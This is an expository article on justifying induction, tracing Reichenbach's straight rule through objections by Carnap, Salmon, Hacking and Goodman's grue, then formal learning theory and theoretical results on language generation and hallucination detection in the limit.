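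Carnap suggested letting each rule determine a comprehensive system of wagers and comparing the total balances. This reveals differences that don't show up in the limit. Suppose balls are drawn in a repeating pattern of nine red and one black, and two people bet one dollar at even odds on every draw after the first, each on the colour their current estimate favours. After a million draws, the person who uses the straight rule is almost 800,000 dollars ahead, and the person who swaps the observed frequencies of red and black is behind by the same amount.

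If red and black balls alternate instead, beginning with red, the result is reversed. After every odd number of draws, red is ahead and the next ball is black, so the person who uses the straight rule bets on red and loses, while the other person wins. After an even number of draws the colours are tied, and neither person bets. Both estimates still approach the correct limiting frequency of 1/2. To say which rule is better overall, Carnap would have to decide how much weight to give each sequence, and he conceded that there was "not even an exact formulation" of that task.

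Salmon reached a similar verdict in his 1960s lectures, published as *The Foundations of Scientific Inference*. He compared a rule that treats past instances as evidence for a generalization with one that treats them as irrelevant and one that treats them as evidence against it. Salmon believed that the last two are demonstrably unsatisfactory. Convergence is enough to show this if someone follows them forever. For example, if the limiting frequency is 0.9, a person who always subtracts the observed frequency from 1 will produce estimates that approach 0.1. But if the person does this for a million draws and then switches to the straight rule, convergence provides no objection. Salmon concluded that Reichenbach's argument, once made precise, has the serious defect of "equally justifying too wide a variety of rules".

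In 1991, Salmon still maintained that Reichenbach's programme can succeed with some additional considerations, and that a crucial one is in Reichenbach's own writings. Learning theorists have since proposed comparing convergent methods by how often they revise their conclusions. Salmon himself proposed adding consistency conditions, and he argued in *On Vindicating Induction* that the straight rule's rivals lead to contradictions when we apply them to the same data in different ways.

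## Attempts to pick out one rule among those that converge

After Carnap's criticism, defenders of Reichenbach needed a further requirement that the straight rule meets and other convergent rules do not. Reichenbach had already suggested two reasons for preferring his rule. Salmon worked on the problem from the 1950s to the 1990s, and in 1994 Cory Juhl proposed choosing rules by how fast they converge.

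### The smallest risk

In *Probability and Induction*, Reichenbach calls a correction of zero "the value of the smallest risk", because any other correction may make convergence slower. He doesn't explain how to measure risk, and the argument depends on the measure.

One common measure of an estimate is its worst possible error. After 90 red balls in 100 draws, the limiting frequency of red could still be any number from 0 to 1. The straight rule's estimate of 0.9 could therefore be wrong by as much as 0.9, while an estimate of 0.5 could be wrong by at most 0.5, which is the smallest worst error any estimate can have. By this measure the best rule is to answer 0.5 whatever the draws have been, but that rule converges to the limiting frequency only if that frequency is 0.5.

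Reichenbach's remark makes more sense if we imagine someone choosing the correction blindly. If the observed frequency is 0.9, the limiting frequency is 0.8, and a coin toss decides whether to add or subtract 0.1, the estimate will be either right or wrong by 0.2. The average error is 0.1, the same as without a correction, but the average squared error doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. A correction that is equally likely to go up or down never reduces the average error and always increases the average squared error.

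In this sense an unknown correction is riskier than none. But Laplace's correction isn't random, since it always moves the estimate towards one half. By the same calculation, adding a random correction to Laplace's rule makes that rule riskier too. The calculation therefore gives us a reason not to add random corrections to whatever rule we start from, but no reason to start from the straight rule.

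Risk also depends on what the estimate is for. An insurer who underestimates a death rate may go bankrupt, while one who overestimates it loses a few customers, so an insurer has a reason to adjust the estimate upwards. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, Creary (1969) argues that people can justifiably let a frequency guide their predictions only if they know how much is at stake, and that Reichenbach does not account for this. He concludes that no reasonable practical standpoint justifies the straight rule without a rule for applying the frequencies it yields.

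Reichenbach's other reason was simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* explains that he meant *descriptive simplicity*, which is how convenient a description is compared with others that mean the same thing. For example, we can give a distance in metres or inches, and choosing the more convenient unit can't make the answer false. He distinguished this from *inductive simplicity*, which applies when two hypotheses differ in content and we think the simpler one is more likely to be true.

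If all convergent rules were equivalent, we could safely pick the one with the shortest formula. Salmon objected that both kinds of simplicity apply to statements, not rules. He added that convergent rules are "not in any sense empirically equivalent", because they do not converge uniformly. After any number of draws, some convergent rules still give very different estimates.

### Estimates that add up

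Salmon then looked for conditions that estimates must meet to make sense. His *normalizing conditions* require that no estimate is negative, and that the estimates for a set of outcomes add up to 1 if exactly one of those outcomes must occur each time. Limiting frequencies have both properties, so estimates that violate either condition can't all be correct.

These conditions exclude the rule that adds 1/*n* to the observed frequency, even though it converges. If two of the first ten balls are red and eight are black, the rule gives estimates of 0.3 for red and 0.9 for black. But the two frequencies must add up to 1, so an estimate of 0.3 for red implies 0.7 for black, which contradicts the rule's own estimate of 0.9.

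With two colours, if a rule adds a correction *c(n)* that depends only on the number of draws to each observed frequency, its estimates sum to 1 + 2*c(n)*. The normalizing conditions require a sum of 1, so they exclude every such correction except zero, which gives the straight rule.

Corrections that also depend on the observed frequency are still allowed, provided that they take from one colour what they add to the other. Laplace's rule does this, giving 3/12 for red and 9/12 for black. Unfortunately, so does the rule that subtracts each frequency from 1, which swaps the two and gives 0.8 for red and 0.2 for black. With three colours, this subtraction no longer works. Frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which add up to 2. But halving these numbers gives 0.25, 0.35 and 0.4, which add up to 1 and still give the rarest colour the highest estimate.

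### The same evidence in other words

Halving works for three colours, but with four we would have to divide by three. Laplace's rule also depends on the number of categories. In its general form, with *m* cases of an outcome in *n* observations and *k* categories, its estimate is

> (*m* + 1)/(*n* + *k*).

If two of ten balls are red and we sort the balls into red and not red, the estimate for red is 3/12, or 0.25. If we sort them into red, white and blue, it is 3/13, or about 0.23, even though the frequency we want to estimate hasn't changed. The same change of categories lowers the upside-down rule's estimate from 0.8 to 0.4.

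Salmon's criterion of *linguistic invariance* excludes both rules. It requires an estimate to depend on the content of the evidence and not on the words used to express it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that he used the criterion against Carnap's "continuum" of inductive methods. These methods mix the observed frequency with 1/*k* in various proportions, so dividing the categories more finely changes the estimate under every method except the straight rule, which gives 1/*k* no weight.

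A short proof shows how strong the two requirements are together, at least for rules whose estimates depend only on *m* and *n*. Suppose one person sorts ten balls into red, white and blue, and another sorts them into blue and not blue. Both must give the same estimate for blue, and each person's estimates must add up to 1, so the estimate for "not blue" must equal the sum of the estimates for red and white. Therefore the estimate for two balls in ten is twice the estimate for one in ten, the estimate for three in ten is three times the estimate for one in ten, and so on up to ten in ten.

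An outcome that was never observed must get an estimate of 0, because combining two such outcomes gives another that was never observed, and 0 is the only number that equals twice itself. It follows, without using convergence, that an outcome observed ten times in ten must get 1, one observed once in ten must get 1/10, and in general one observed *m* times in *n* must get *m*/*n*.

Hacking (1965), in *Discussion*, found Salmon's conclusion "so remarkable that it may be worth recording some difficulties". One awkward consequence is that after a single red ball is drawn, the estimate for red must be 1 and the estimate for every other colour 0. Laplace's rule avoids these extremes by making the estimate depend on the number of categories. Anyone who wants to be more cautious than the straight rule after one draw must give up one of the proof's assumptions.

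### The order of the draws

The most vulnerable assumption is that only *m* and *n* matter, partly because it requires treating all colours alike. Someone could add two imaginary draws to the data, always count one as red, and divide the other among the remaining colours. With two red balls in ten, this person's estimate for red is 3/12 whether there are two categories or three, and the estimates still add up to 1. We can ask why red deserves the extra draw, but we can't object that the estimates change with the choice of words.

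Ignoring the order of the draws is also an assumption, which a *last-ball rule* does not make. For the first million draws, this rule gives an estimate of 1 for the colour of the latest ball and 0 for every other colour. After that, it applies the straight rule to the millionth ball and all later ones.

This rule converges, because leaving out finitely many draws doesn't change a limiting frequency. Its estimates are never negative and always add up to 1. They also don't depend on how we group the colors. If the latest ball is red, for example, both "red" and "red or white" get an estimate of 1. But if 90 of the first 100 balls are red and the hundredth is black, the estimate for red is 0.

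To exclude such rules, we need a *symmetry* condition, under which the estimate does not depend on the order of the observations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hacking showed in papers from 1965 and 1968 that consistency, symmetry and invariance together single out the straight rule among convergent rules. Hacking strengthens Salmon's consistency and invariance conditions and adds symmetry.

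People who regard probabilities as degrees of belief commonly accept symmetry. It is harder for Salmon to accept, because he thought that probabilities must come entirely from observed frequencies. Suppose a machine makes 100 parts and only the last ten are defective. Symmetry requires the same estimate as if the ten defective parts had been scattered evenly through the batch. That is reasonable if the order of the parts doesn't help predict later ones, but it would help a great deal if a tool had worn down, and whether one has is a question of fact.

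Salmon accepted this difficulty. In 1991 he wrote that Reichenbach was trying to justify a method for "primitive knowledge", a method people could use before making any other inductions. Such people have no earlier results to support an assumption about order, so they are not entitled to make it.

Salmon thought he could complete the argument with Reichenbach's own distinction between the *context of discovery*, in which scientists arrive at a hypothesis, and the *context of justification*, in which they test it. He proposed that we may bet on symmetry in the context of discovery, without evidence for it, and then confirm or reject it in the context of justification.

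Scientists do test such assumptions, but the tests also rely on induction. For example, we might compare the machine's early batches with its late ones and conclude from the lack of a trend that there will be none in future. Someone using the last-ball rule would consider only the latest comparison. The test can therefore support the straight rule only if we have already decided how to learn from tests.

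Salmon also took up the philosopher John Clendinnen's suggestion that we adopt the simplest system of predicting rules that is compatible with the known facts and "exemplified in" them. This counts against the last-ball rule, since nothing in the first hundred draws exemplifies a change at draw one million. Salmon considered the suggestion a significant but perhaps not decisive contribution. Clendinnen's criterion applies directly to rules, unlike Reichenbach's descriptive simplicity, but we would still need a reason to think that a simple rule will get close to the limiting frequency sooner than a complicated one.

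### Grue

Invariance also provides an argument against the straight rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone observes them before a certain date, say 2100, and blue if nobody does. If we have observed a hundred emeralds and all were green, all were also grue. The straight rule therefore gives an estimate of 1 for both green and grue.

If people go on examining new emeralds after 2100, these estimates can't both be right. A new emerald examined after that date is grue only if it is blue, so if the limiting frequency of green is 1, the limiting frequency of grue must be 0. Laplace's rule gave 0.25 and 0.23 for the same frequency when we changed the categories, but here replacing "green" with "grue" changes the implied limiting frequency of green from 1 to 0.

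Reichenbach's answer to Russell's artificial classes applies here too. If emeralds stay green after 2100, the straight rule's estimate for grue will eventually fall towards 0. The rule therefore keeps its guarantee of convergence, but it leads to contradictions before the limit, and Salmon had rejected the other rules for doing that.

Hitchcock (2017), in *Introductory Essay*, points out that Goodman's riddle makes even the simplest inductive rule inconsistent if we apply it to every predicate, and that Salmon thought his vindication needed an answer to the riddle. In his 1963 paper, Salmon argues that the straight rule does not lead to contradiction if we suitably restrict the predicates we apply it to.

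One natural restriction is to allow only predicates that people can learn from examples and apply by looking. We can sort green things from blue ones without a calendar, but we need one to pick out grue things. The restriction doesn't help Laplace's rule, because "white" and "blue" are as easy to learn as "red". It also excludes much of the vocabulary of science, since nobody can tell by looking whether a substance melts above 2000 degrees.

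In his 1965 reply *On Failing to Vindicate Induction*, Brian Skyrms argued that no solution based on excluding odd predicates would work, including Salmon's. He also argued that Reichenbach cannot defend his definition of the aim of induction without using predicates that raise similar paradoxes.

The clairvoyant seems to be a good illustration. Reichenbach maintained that any successful clairvoyant's hits and misses form a series with a limit. But a toss is a "hit" if it lands heads when the clairvoyant predicted heads, or tails when the clairvoyant predicted tails. Like "grue", the word applies to different results on different occasions. If we exclude it, Reichenbach can no longer use the series of hits to show that his aim covers every kind of successful prediction. If we allow it, we need another reason to exclude "grue". Learning theorists later approached the riddle without banning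 words, by counting how often a method changes its conjecture.

### Getting there sooner

Juhl returned to Reichenbach's aim of finding limiting frequencies and asked what follows if we want to achieve it as quickly as possible. Nielsen and Wofsey, in *Speed-Optimal Induction and Dynamic Coherence*, set out his standard in three steps:

- One rule *beats* another in a given world and at a given margin if, from some observation onwards, its estimates stay within that margin of the limiting frequency, while the other rule's estimate at that observation is still outside it.
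- One rule is *faster* than another if it beats the other in some world at some margin and the other never beats it in any world at any margin.
- A convergent rule is *speed-optimal* if no convergent rule is faster.

This is the dominance principle applied to time. It doesn't require a rule to be the fastest in every world, which would be impossible because a lucky guess can always reach the truth before the evidence supports it.

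A convergent rule can be needlessly slow. Suppose the straight rule is changed only in its estimate after two opening tails, from 0 to 0.5. After one tail, the altered rule estimates the frequency of heads as 0, but its next estimate will be 0.5 whether the second toss lands heads or tails. It gains nothing by waiting, so a better rule would give 0.5 after the first tail. If tails and heads alternate forever, starting with tails, the better rule's estimates stay within 0.2 of the limiting frequency from the first toss, and the altered rule's only from the second.

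Juhl proved that the straight rule does not have this kind of defect. Suppose that six of ten tosses land heads, so the straight rule estimates 0.6, and that another rule estimates 0.7. If every later toss lands tails, the limiting frequency of heads is 0. The straight rule's error is 0.6 at toss ten and shrinks after that, so its estimates stay within 0.6 of the correct value from toss ten on. The other rule's error at toss ten is 0.7, so the straight rule beats it at a margin of 0.6. If the other rule estimates 0.5 instead, the straight rule beats it when every later toss lands heads, because the straight rule's error at toss ten is then 0.4 and the other rule's is 0.5.

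The same comparison works wherever two rules differ, so any rule that departs from the straight rule is slower than it in some world. Sometimes the straight rule is only faster at reaching an estimate that tells us very little, such as one within 0.6 of the correct frequency, but one such case is enough to prevent the other rule from counting as faster.

The proof relies on the fact that the straight rule never lowers its estimate for heads after a head or raises it after a tail. Juhl showed that any convergent rule with this property is speed-optimal, and that some rules without it are too. Laplace's rule has the property, as do its generalizations, which add any fixed number of imaginary heads and tails to the data. Juhl also proved that his standard excludes uncountably many convergent rules, but the straight rule, Laplace's rule and the last-ball rule all meet it, so it gives no reason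 to prefer one of them over the others.

### Conduct that speed excludes

Juhl left open whether every kind of short-run behaviour is compatible with speed-optimality. He wrote that if some kinds are not, this would answer "the chief intuitive objection" to Reichenbach's attempts to vindicate induction. Nielsen and Wofsey proved that some kinds of short-run behaviour are incompatible with speed-optimality.

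They found that speed-optimality requires *dynamic coherence*. A rule's present estimate must lie between the estimates it would give after heads and after tails on the next toss, or equal one of them. It is incoherent to estimate 0.5 now if the next estimate will be 0.6 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Acting on incoherent estimates can also lose money. Someone who sells a ticket for 50 cents today and is certain to buy it back for 60 cents tomorrow will lose 10 cents.

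Nielsen and Wofsey's main theorem is about finite sets of estimates, each paired with the data it responds to. A single speed-optimal rule can give all the estimates in such a set if and only if they are dynamically coherent. When the set leaves out some possible data, coherence compares each estimate with the next ones in the set, but only if the set contains a later estimate however the tosses fall. No one yet knows whether every convergent rule that is coherent throughout is also speed-optimal.

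The theorem excludes the rule that uses 1 minus the observed frequency as its estimate for a million draws and then switches to the straight rule. If 90 percent of the balls are red, the rule's estimate for red jumps from about 0.10 to about 0.90 at the switch, whichever colour is drawn then.

But only the sudden switch is incoherent. During the first million draws, a red ball lowers the estimate for red and a black ball raises it, so the current estimate always lies between the two possible next ones. Nielsen and Wofsey's proof includes a way to continue any coherent beginning without losing speed-optimality, which is to treat the last early estimate as a single observation and apply the straight rule to it and the later draws. If that estimate is 0.10, one red ball brings it to (0.10 + 1)/2 = 0.55, and a second brings it to 0.70. A rule can therefore give upside-down estimates for a million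 draws and still be speed-optimal. It can also give 0.10 for a trillion draws, whatever their colors, because a constant estimate is always coherent.

An auditor also can't detect incoherence from a forecaster's record. Suppose the forecaster estimated 0.5, the coin landed heads, and the next estimate was 0.6. This is coherent as long as the estimate after tails would have been 0.5 or less, and the record doesn't include that estimate because the coin didn't land tails. The same is true at every later toss. By Nielsen and Wofsey's theorem, any finite series of estimates made on one sequence of tosses, however absurd, could come from a speed-optimal rule. To find a violation, the auditor would have to read the rule or ask the forecaster what they would have estimated if the coin had landed the other way.

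## Which guarantees a question allows: formal learning theory

Juhl, Nielsen and Wofsey compared rules for estimating a limiting frequency, but *formal learning theory* covers questions of every kind. A learning theorist specifies a question, its possible answers, the data sequences that might occur, and a standard of success, then asks whether any method meets that standard.

Kevin Kelly writes in *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery* that Reichenbach's vindication has almost no following among philosophers today, but that it inspired formal learning theory, which combines his standards of success with the tools of logic and the theory of computation. In 1963 Putnam used the approach against Carnap, whose theory gives each hypothesis a degree of confirmation. Schulte explains that Putnam asked whether a true generalization would always end up with a degree above one half. Putnam argued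 that Carnap's methods are less reliable than other methods at detecting general patterns. In 1965 he turned to methods that may change their answers, and in 1967 Gold published his work on languages. Clark Glymour and Kelly later applied the approach to scientific method in general.

Sometimes no method can succeed, even in the limit. Neuropsychologists try to infer how the mind divides into modules from which abilities patients lose and keep. In 1994 Glymour argued that some arrangements of modules would produce exactly the same pattern of normal and abnormal abilities, so researchers could not tell them apart with any amount of this evidence. The philosopher Jeffrey Bub showed in the same year that a reliable method exists if we make restrictive assumptions about how the modules are connected.

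### A ladder of guarantees

Let us say that data *refute* a claim if it is false in every possible world that begins with those data, and *prove* it if it is true in every such world. Which worlds count as possible depends on what the inquirer already knows. With these two words we can define five guarantees:

| Guarantee | What the inquirer can count on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision by a deadline | By a time fixed in advance, the data prove or refute the claim | "The first hundred ravens are all black" |
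| Decision | At some time, the data prove or refute the claim | "The first white raven has an even number", for someone who knows that a white raven will appear |
| Verification | If the claim is true, the data eventually prove it | "Some raven is white" |
| Refutation | If the claim is false, the data eventually refute it | "All ravens are black" |
| Identification in the limit | Some method's answer eventually becomes correct and stays correct | "All but finitely many swans are white", for someone who knows that this is true of either white or black |

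The top two guarantees correspond to Gold's fixed-time and finite identification. Verification and refutation are at the same level, since a claim is verifiable exactly when its denial is refutable. Each guarantee implies those at lower levels. For example, a learner can identify the truth about a verifiable claim in the limit by answering "false" until the data prove the claim, and "true" from then on.

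Joining verifiable claims with "or" produces a verifiable claim, even if there are infinitely many of them, because proving one proves the whole. With "and", the result is guaranteed to be verifiable only if the number of claims is finite. We can verify "raven 1 is black", "raven 2 is black" and so on by looking at one bird each, but together they amount to "all ravens are black", which no number of birds can prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these rules for "or" and "and" are the axioms for open sets in topology, a branch of mathematics from which learning theorists have borrowed many results.

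Refutability is stricter than falsifiability, the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific statement be capable of conflicting with some possible observation. "The first raven is black and some later raven is white" is falsifiable, because a white first raven would conflict with it. But if all ravens are black, the statement is false and no observation will ever refute it.

### Emeralds

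For the raven question, the bold method identifies the truth in the limit by answering "all are black" until a white raven appears. Goodman's riddle has a similar structure. To define grue by position instead of date, call a sequence of emeralds *grue(t)* if every emerald before number *t* is green and the rest are blue. Suppose the emeralds are either all green or grue(*t*) for some *t*.

Each grue claim can then be decided after a fixed number of emeralds. Grue(5), for example, is true exactly when the first four emeralds are green and the fifth is blue, so five emeralds are enough to decide it. "All emeralds are green" is refutable but not verifiable, like "all ravens are black". No fixed number of emeralds is guaranteed to settle the whole question, because the first blue emerald could appear at any position.

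The encyclopedia compares two rules. Until a blue emerald appears, the natural rule conjectures that all emeralds are green. If the first blue emerald is number *t*, the rule switches to grue(*t*). The gruesome rule conjectures grue(*n* + 1) after *n* green emeralds, which means that the next emerald will be the first blue one. If the emeralds are grue(*t*), both rules end up correct, and the gruesome rule is correct one emerald earlier. But if all emeralds are green, the natural rule is correct from the start and the gruesome rule is always wrong.

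People who had grown up with the word "grue" would have to agree that the gruesome rule fails in one of the possible worlds, so the argument doesn't rely on banning the word or assuming that green is a more natural property. But the conclusion depends on which worlds are possible, and Schulte mentions versions of the riddle in which the same kind of analysis favours grue. It also applies only to rules that never stop projecting grue.

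### Swans

Rules with exceptions are harder. Suppose an ornithologist knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of observed swans proves or refutes either answer. After 50 black swans and 100 white ones, either colour may be the exception.

Keeping a conjecture until the data refute it works for ravens, but it fails here. Someone who starts with "all but finitely many swans are white" and then sees only black ones can treat each one as another exception and never give up the false answer.

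One method that does work, according to the encyclopedia, is to keep the current answer until more than 70 percent of the swans observed have the other colour. Suppose the ornithologist starts by favouring black, the first 50 swans are black, and all the rest are white. The ornithologist switches to white at swan 167, when 117 of the swans observed are white, and never switches back. The method succeeds in every world the ornithologist considers possible, because a finite number of exceptions eventually becomes a negligible share of the total.

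No swan can ever settle this question the way a white raven settles the raven question. After swan 167, the ornithologist still can't rule out that every later swan will be black.

### When convergence is possible

A theorem that the encyclopedia takes from Kelly's 1996 book explains why the swans allow convergence although neither answer is refutable:

Some method identifies the correct answer in the limit if and only if every answer is a finite or countable disjunction of refutable claims.

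A disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B or C", and it is countable if we can number its parts 1, 2, 3 and so on. "All but finitely many swans are white" is equivalent to "no swan is black, or at most one is, or at most two are", and so on without end. Each part is refutable. A third black swan, for example, refutes "at most two swans are black". The other answer can be split up the same way with the colours swapped, so the swan question meets the condition.

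The condition is sufficient because a method can put the refutable parts of all the answers into one numbered list and always give the answer to which the first unrefuted part belongs. At least one part is true. Only finitely many parts come before the first true one, and they are all false, so the data eventually refute them. The data never refute the true part, so from then on the method gives the correct answer.

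For the swans, the list could be "no black swans, no white swans, at most one black swan, at most one white swan", and so on. With this list, the method answers that all but finitely many swans are the color seen more often so far. After 50 black swans and 100 white ones, for example, the first surviving part is "at most 50 black swans", so the method answers that all but finitely many are white.

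The condition is also necessary. Suppose that some method identifies the correct answer in the limit. Then "white" is correct exactly when the method answers "white" at every stage from the first on, or from the second on, and so on. Each of these parts is refutable, because a single different answer at or after its starting stage refutes it.

The swan question fails the condition if the ornithologist must also allow for infinitely many swans of each colour. An adversary could show white swans until the method answers that all but finitely many are white, then black swans until it answers that all but finitely many are black, and so on. If at some stage the method never gives the answer the adversary is waiting for, the adversary continues with the same colour for ever, and the method never reaches the truth. If it always gives that answer, there are infinitely many swans of each colour,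 and the method keeps changing its answer. The original guarantee therefore relied on the assumption that at least one colour appears only finitely often, which no finite number of swans can confirm.

### Asking for the impossible

Defenders of convergence draw their first reply to the short-run problem from the ladder. Critics complain that a convergent method has no deadline, but no method can have one for the raven question, and for the swan question no method can even recognize that it has succeeded. Rejecting a method for these questions because it only converges therefore means rejecting it for lacking something no method could have.

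Computer scientists reason in the same way about the *halting problem*, the task of determining whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so they don't blame programmers for failing to write one. Kelly, Schulte and Juhl (1997) treat inductive uncertainty and uncomputability from a single point of view in *Learning Theory and the Philosophy of Science*.

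This reply excuses a method only where no stronger guarantee is possible. If someone wants to know whether the first hundred ravens are all black, a method that merely converges is a bad one, since looking at those hundred ravens answers the question. Critics are right to demand more there, and they can use the ladder to see how much more.

The reply deals with the missing deadline, but it doesn't help us choose among convergent methods. A method that answers "some raven is white" through a million black ravens before switching to the bold method also converges, and the impossibility of a deadline doesn't justify its first million answers. To criticize them, we need a further standard, such as how often a method changes its answer. The reply also doesn't help people who must act before the method has converged. They may be able to get a stronger guarantee by assuming something about the data,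 such as randomness.

They may also be able to manage without the full answer. In one example from recent research on languages, a learner who can't identify a language even in the limit can still do something useful with it almost at once.

### Naming a language

In Gold's model, a teacher chooses a language (a set of strings) from a list of candidates and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, so that each one eventually appears. The learner sees only strings in the language and names a candidate after each. Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in the limit, even when the candidates are a fairly simple class such as the *regular languages*, which machines with finitely many internal states can recognize.

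*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with sets of integers instead of strings. In a simplified version of the paper's example, the candidates are "all integers from 0 up", "all integers from −1 up", "all integers from −2 up" and so on, together with "all integers". An adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner names "from 0 up". The learner must do so eventually, or it would fail if that were the correct answer. The adversary then shows −1 and continues counting upwards until the learner names "from −1 up", then shows −2, and so on. If this continues forever, the adversary shows every integer, so the correct answer is "all integers", but the learner keeps changing its answer.

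A learner who sees only correct examples can discover that a guess is too small, but not that it is too large. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin found the exact condition for identification. Every language on the list must contain a finite set of strings that does not fit inside any smaller candidate contained in that language. "All integers" has no such set, because every finite set of integers also fits inside a candidate that has a smallest member.

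If the teacher also shows strings that don't belong to the language and labels them as wrong, every false guess can be refuted. The learner can then go through any countable list of candidates and always name the first one that has not yet been refuted.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) shows the same contrast for detecting hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce. In the paper's formal model, a detector must determine in the limit whether all the outputs of a generator belong to an unknown language. If the detector sees only correct examples, detection is possible for exactly those lists of languages that a learner can identify. If it also sees labelled errors, detection is possible for every countable list.

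### Producing new strings

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's teacher but changed the learner's task. After each example, the learner must produce a string instead of naming the language, and nobody tells it whether the string is correct. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the language and has not yet appeared among the examples. They proved that some algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages.

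The task is trivial for the sets of integers. If the largest number so far is 7, the learner outputs 8, which belongs to every candidate set that contains 7. Its outputs are correct from the first example on, although no learner can identify the set.

Other lists require more care. A learner could produce strings from the first candidate that fits the examples, but as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains, this fails if a larger language comes before the correct one. Suppose the list begins with "all strings", followed by "all strings of even length", and the second is correct. No example will refute the first candidate, so the learner may keep producing strings of odd length for ever.

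*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines how Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this. After *n* examples, the algorithm goes through the first *n* candidates on the list in order and keeps each one that fits the examples and is contained in every earlier candidate it kept. It then produces a new string from the last candidate it kept.

Only finitely many candidates come before the correct language. The examples eventually rule out those that don't contain it, and from then on the algorithm keeps the correct language. Any later candidate it keeps is contained in the correct language, so the algorithm can generate correct strings from that candidate without identifying which candidate is the correct one.

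The algorithm may achieve this safety by drawing its strings from smaller and smaller parts of the language, as someone might avoid mistakes in French by using only a few safe phrases. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) reports that many natural requirements to cover more of the language make the task almost as hard as identifying the language.

These theorems are about abstract generators, not actual language models. Each candidate language stands for a way the world might be, and its strings stand for the statements that would be true in that world. Karbasi and colleagues list the simplifications: every statement is plainly right or wrong, the examples contain no errors, users give no prompts, and computing power is unlimited. They argue that a task impossible under such favourable conditions will probably be at least as hard for real systems. Positive results are harder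 to transfer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm relies on a list certain to contain the correct language. Developers of language models have no such list, so the theorem gives no reason to expect any particular model to stop producing false statements.

### How many examples are enough

Generation in the limit is again a promise without a deadline. Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, distinguish three versions by what the required number of examples may depend on:

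| Guarantee | The number may depend on | Which lists allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Generation in the limit | The language and the order of the examples | Every countable list |
| Non-uniform generation | The language | Every countable list |
| Uniform generation | Neither | Every finite list and some infinite ones |

Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju proved the result for non-uniform generation. However, *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reports that non-uniform generation requires more than checking whether particular strings belong to particular candidates, which is all Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm needs.

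Li and Zhang have also translated results from thirty papers, some of them only in part, into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In the process they found and repaired a gap in a proof in *Pareto-optimal Non-uniform Language Generation* (2025), without changing the theorem.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that every finite list of candidate languages allows uniform generation. The same is not true of identification. If the candidates are "all strings" and "all strings of even length", a teacher can show any number of strings of even length before showing an odd one, so no fixed number of examples is sure to reveal the language. But a learner that only produces new strings of even length is correct from the start, whichever language it is.

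The deadline may still be very late. Suppose two candidates have exactly one million strings in common, and the teacher shows these first. Any new string the learner then produces is wrong for at least one candidate. A million examples are therefore not enough, but one more identifies the language.

Jiaxun Li, Vinod Raman and Ambuj Tewari found the general condition for uniform generation. In the version given in *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025), *m* examples are enough unless some of the candidates have *m* or more strings in common, but only finitely many. If the candidates that fit the examples share infinitely many strings, the learner can safely produce any shared string it has not yet seen.

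Arenas and colleagues calculated how large *m* can get. For five regular languages over a two-letter alphabet, each recognized by a machine with ten states, their upper bound is 2 to the power of 100,000, a number with more than 30,000 digits. They also proved that *m* must grow at this double-exponential rate for some families of regular languages. For some simpler classes it grows only exponentially, which they still consider infeasible.

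For *context-free languages*, which can include nested structures such as matching brackets, every pair of infinite languages has a deadline, but no algorithm can calculate one from their grammars. For any program, Arenas and colleagues construct two grammars whose languages share exactly 2<sup>*t*</sup> strings if the program stops after *t* steps. A deadline for these languages would give an upper bound on how long the program could run before stopping, so an algorithm that could always calculate a deadline could solve the halting problem. A uniform guarantee is of little practical use if nobody can work out when it takes effect.

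Generators can also succeed with little memory. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that remember only the current example and produce an infinite set of strings instead of a single one. For every countable list of infinite languages, some generator of this kind eventually produces only sets contained in the correct language, if the teacher repeats each example only finitely often. Otherwise, the teacher could keep repeating an example that the generator handles badly and cause the same mistake for ever. Limited memory is a greater obstacle to identification, where a learner that remembers only its last guess can fail with just three candidate languages.

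### Counting mistakes

The time of the last mistake is a crude measure of success. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) points out that a generator that is wrong for a million steps and one that is wrong only at the millionth step make their last mistake at the same time. For the two languages that share a million strings, a generator makes at most one mistake if it produces shared strings for as long as it can.

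For a finite list, each candidate starts with a weight of 1. A string's score is the total weight of the candidates that contain it. At each step, the generator produces the new string with the highest score, and then the teacher shows the next example. Candidates that don't contain the example drop to weight 0, and those that contain the example but not the generator's string double in weight.

The total weight never grows. The generator chose the string with the most weight behind it, so the candidates whose weight doubles had no more weight than those that drop out. But every mistake doubles the weight of the correct language. With 1,000 candidates, the total never exceeds 1,000, and ten doublings would bring the correct language to 1,024, so the generator makes at most nine mistakes. Its last mistake comes no later than the best possible deadline for the list.

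For an infinite list, the number of mistakes depends on the position of the correct language. A version of the algorithm makes at most 60 mistakes if the correct language is the millionth on the list, but some of them may come very late. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold constructed a list on which no generator can make so few mistakes and also match the best known guarantees for when the last one occurs. To settle early on languages near the top of this list, a generator must keep giving them priority over later ones, so it makes about a million mistakes if the millionth language is correct.

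## Minimizing changes of mind

Some language generators have a limit on the number of mistakes they can make. No method for the raven question can have such a limit and still be guaranteed to reach the truth. If the first white raven is number 1,000,001, the bold method wrongly answers "all ravens are black" a million times. *Means-Ends Epistemology* proves that a convergent method can limit its wrong answers in advance only if the data are sure to settle the question eventually, and no finite number of black ravens can settle whether all ravens are black.

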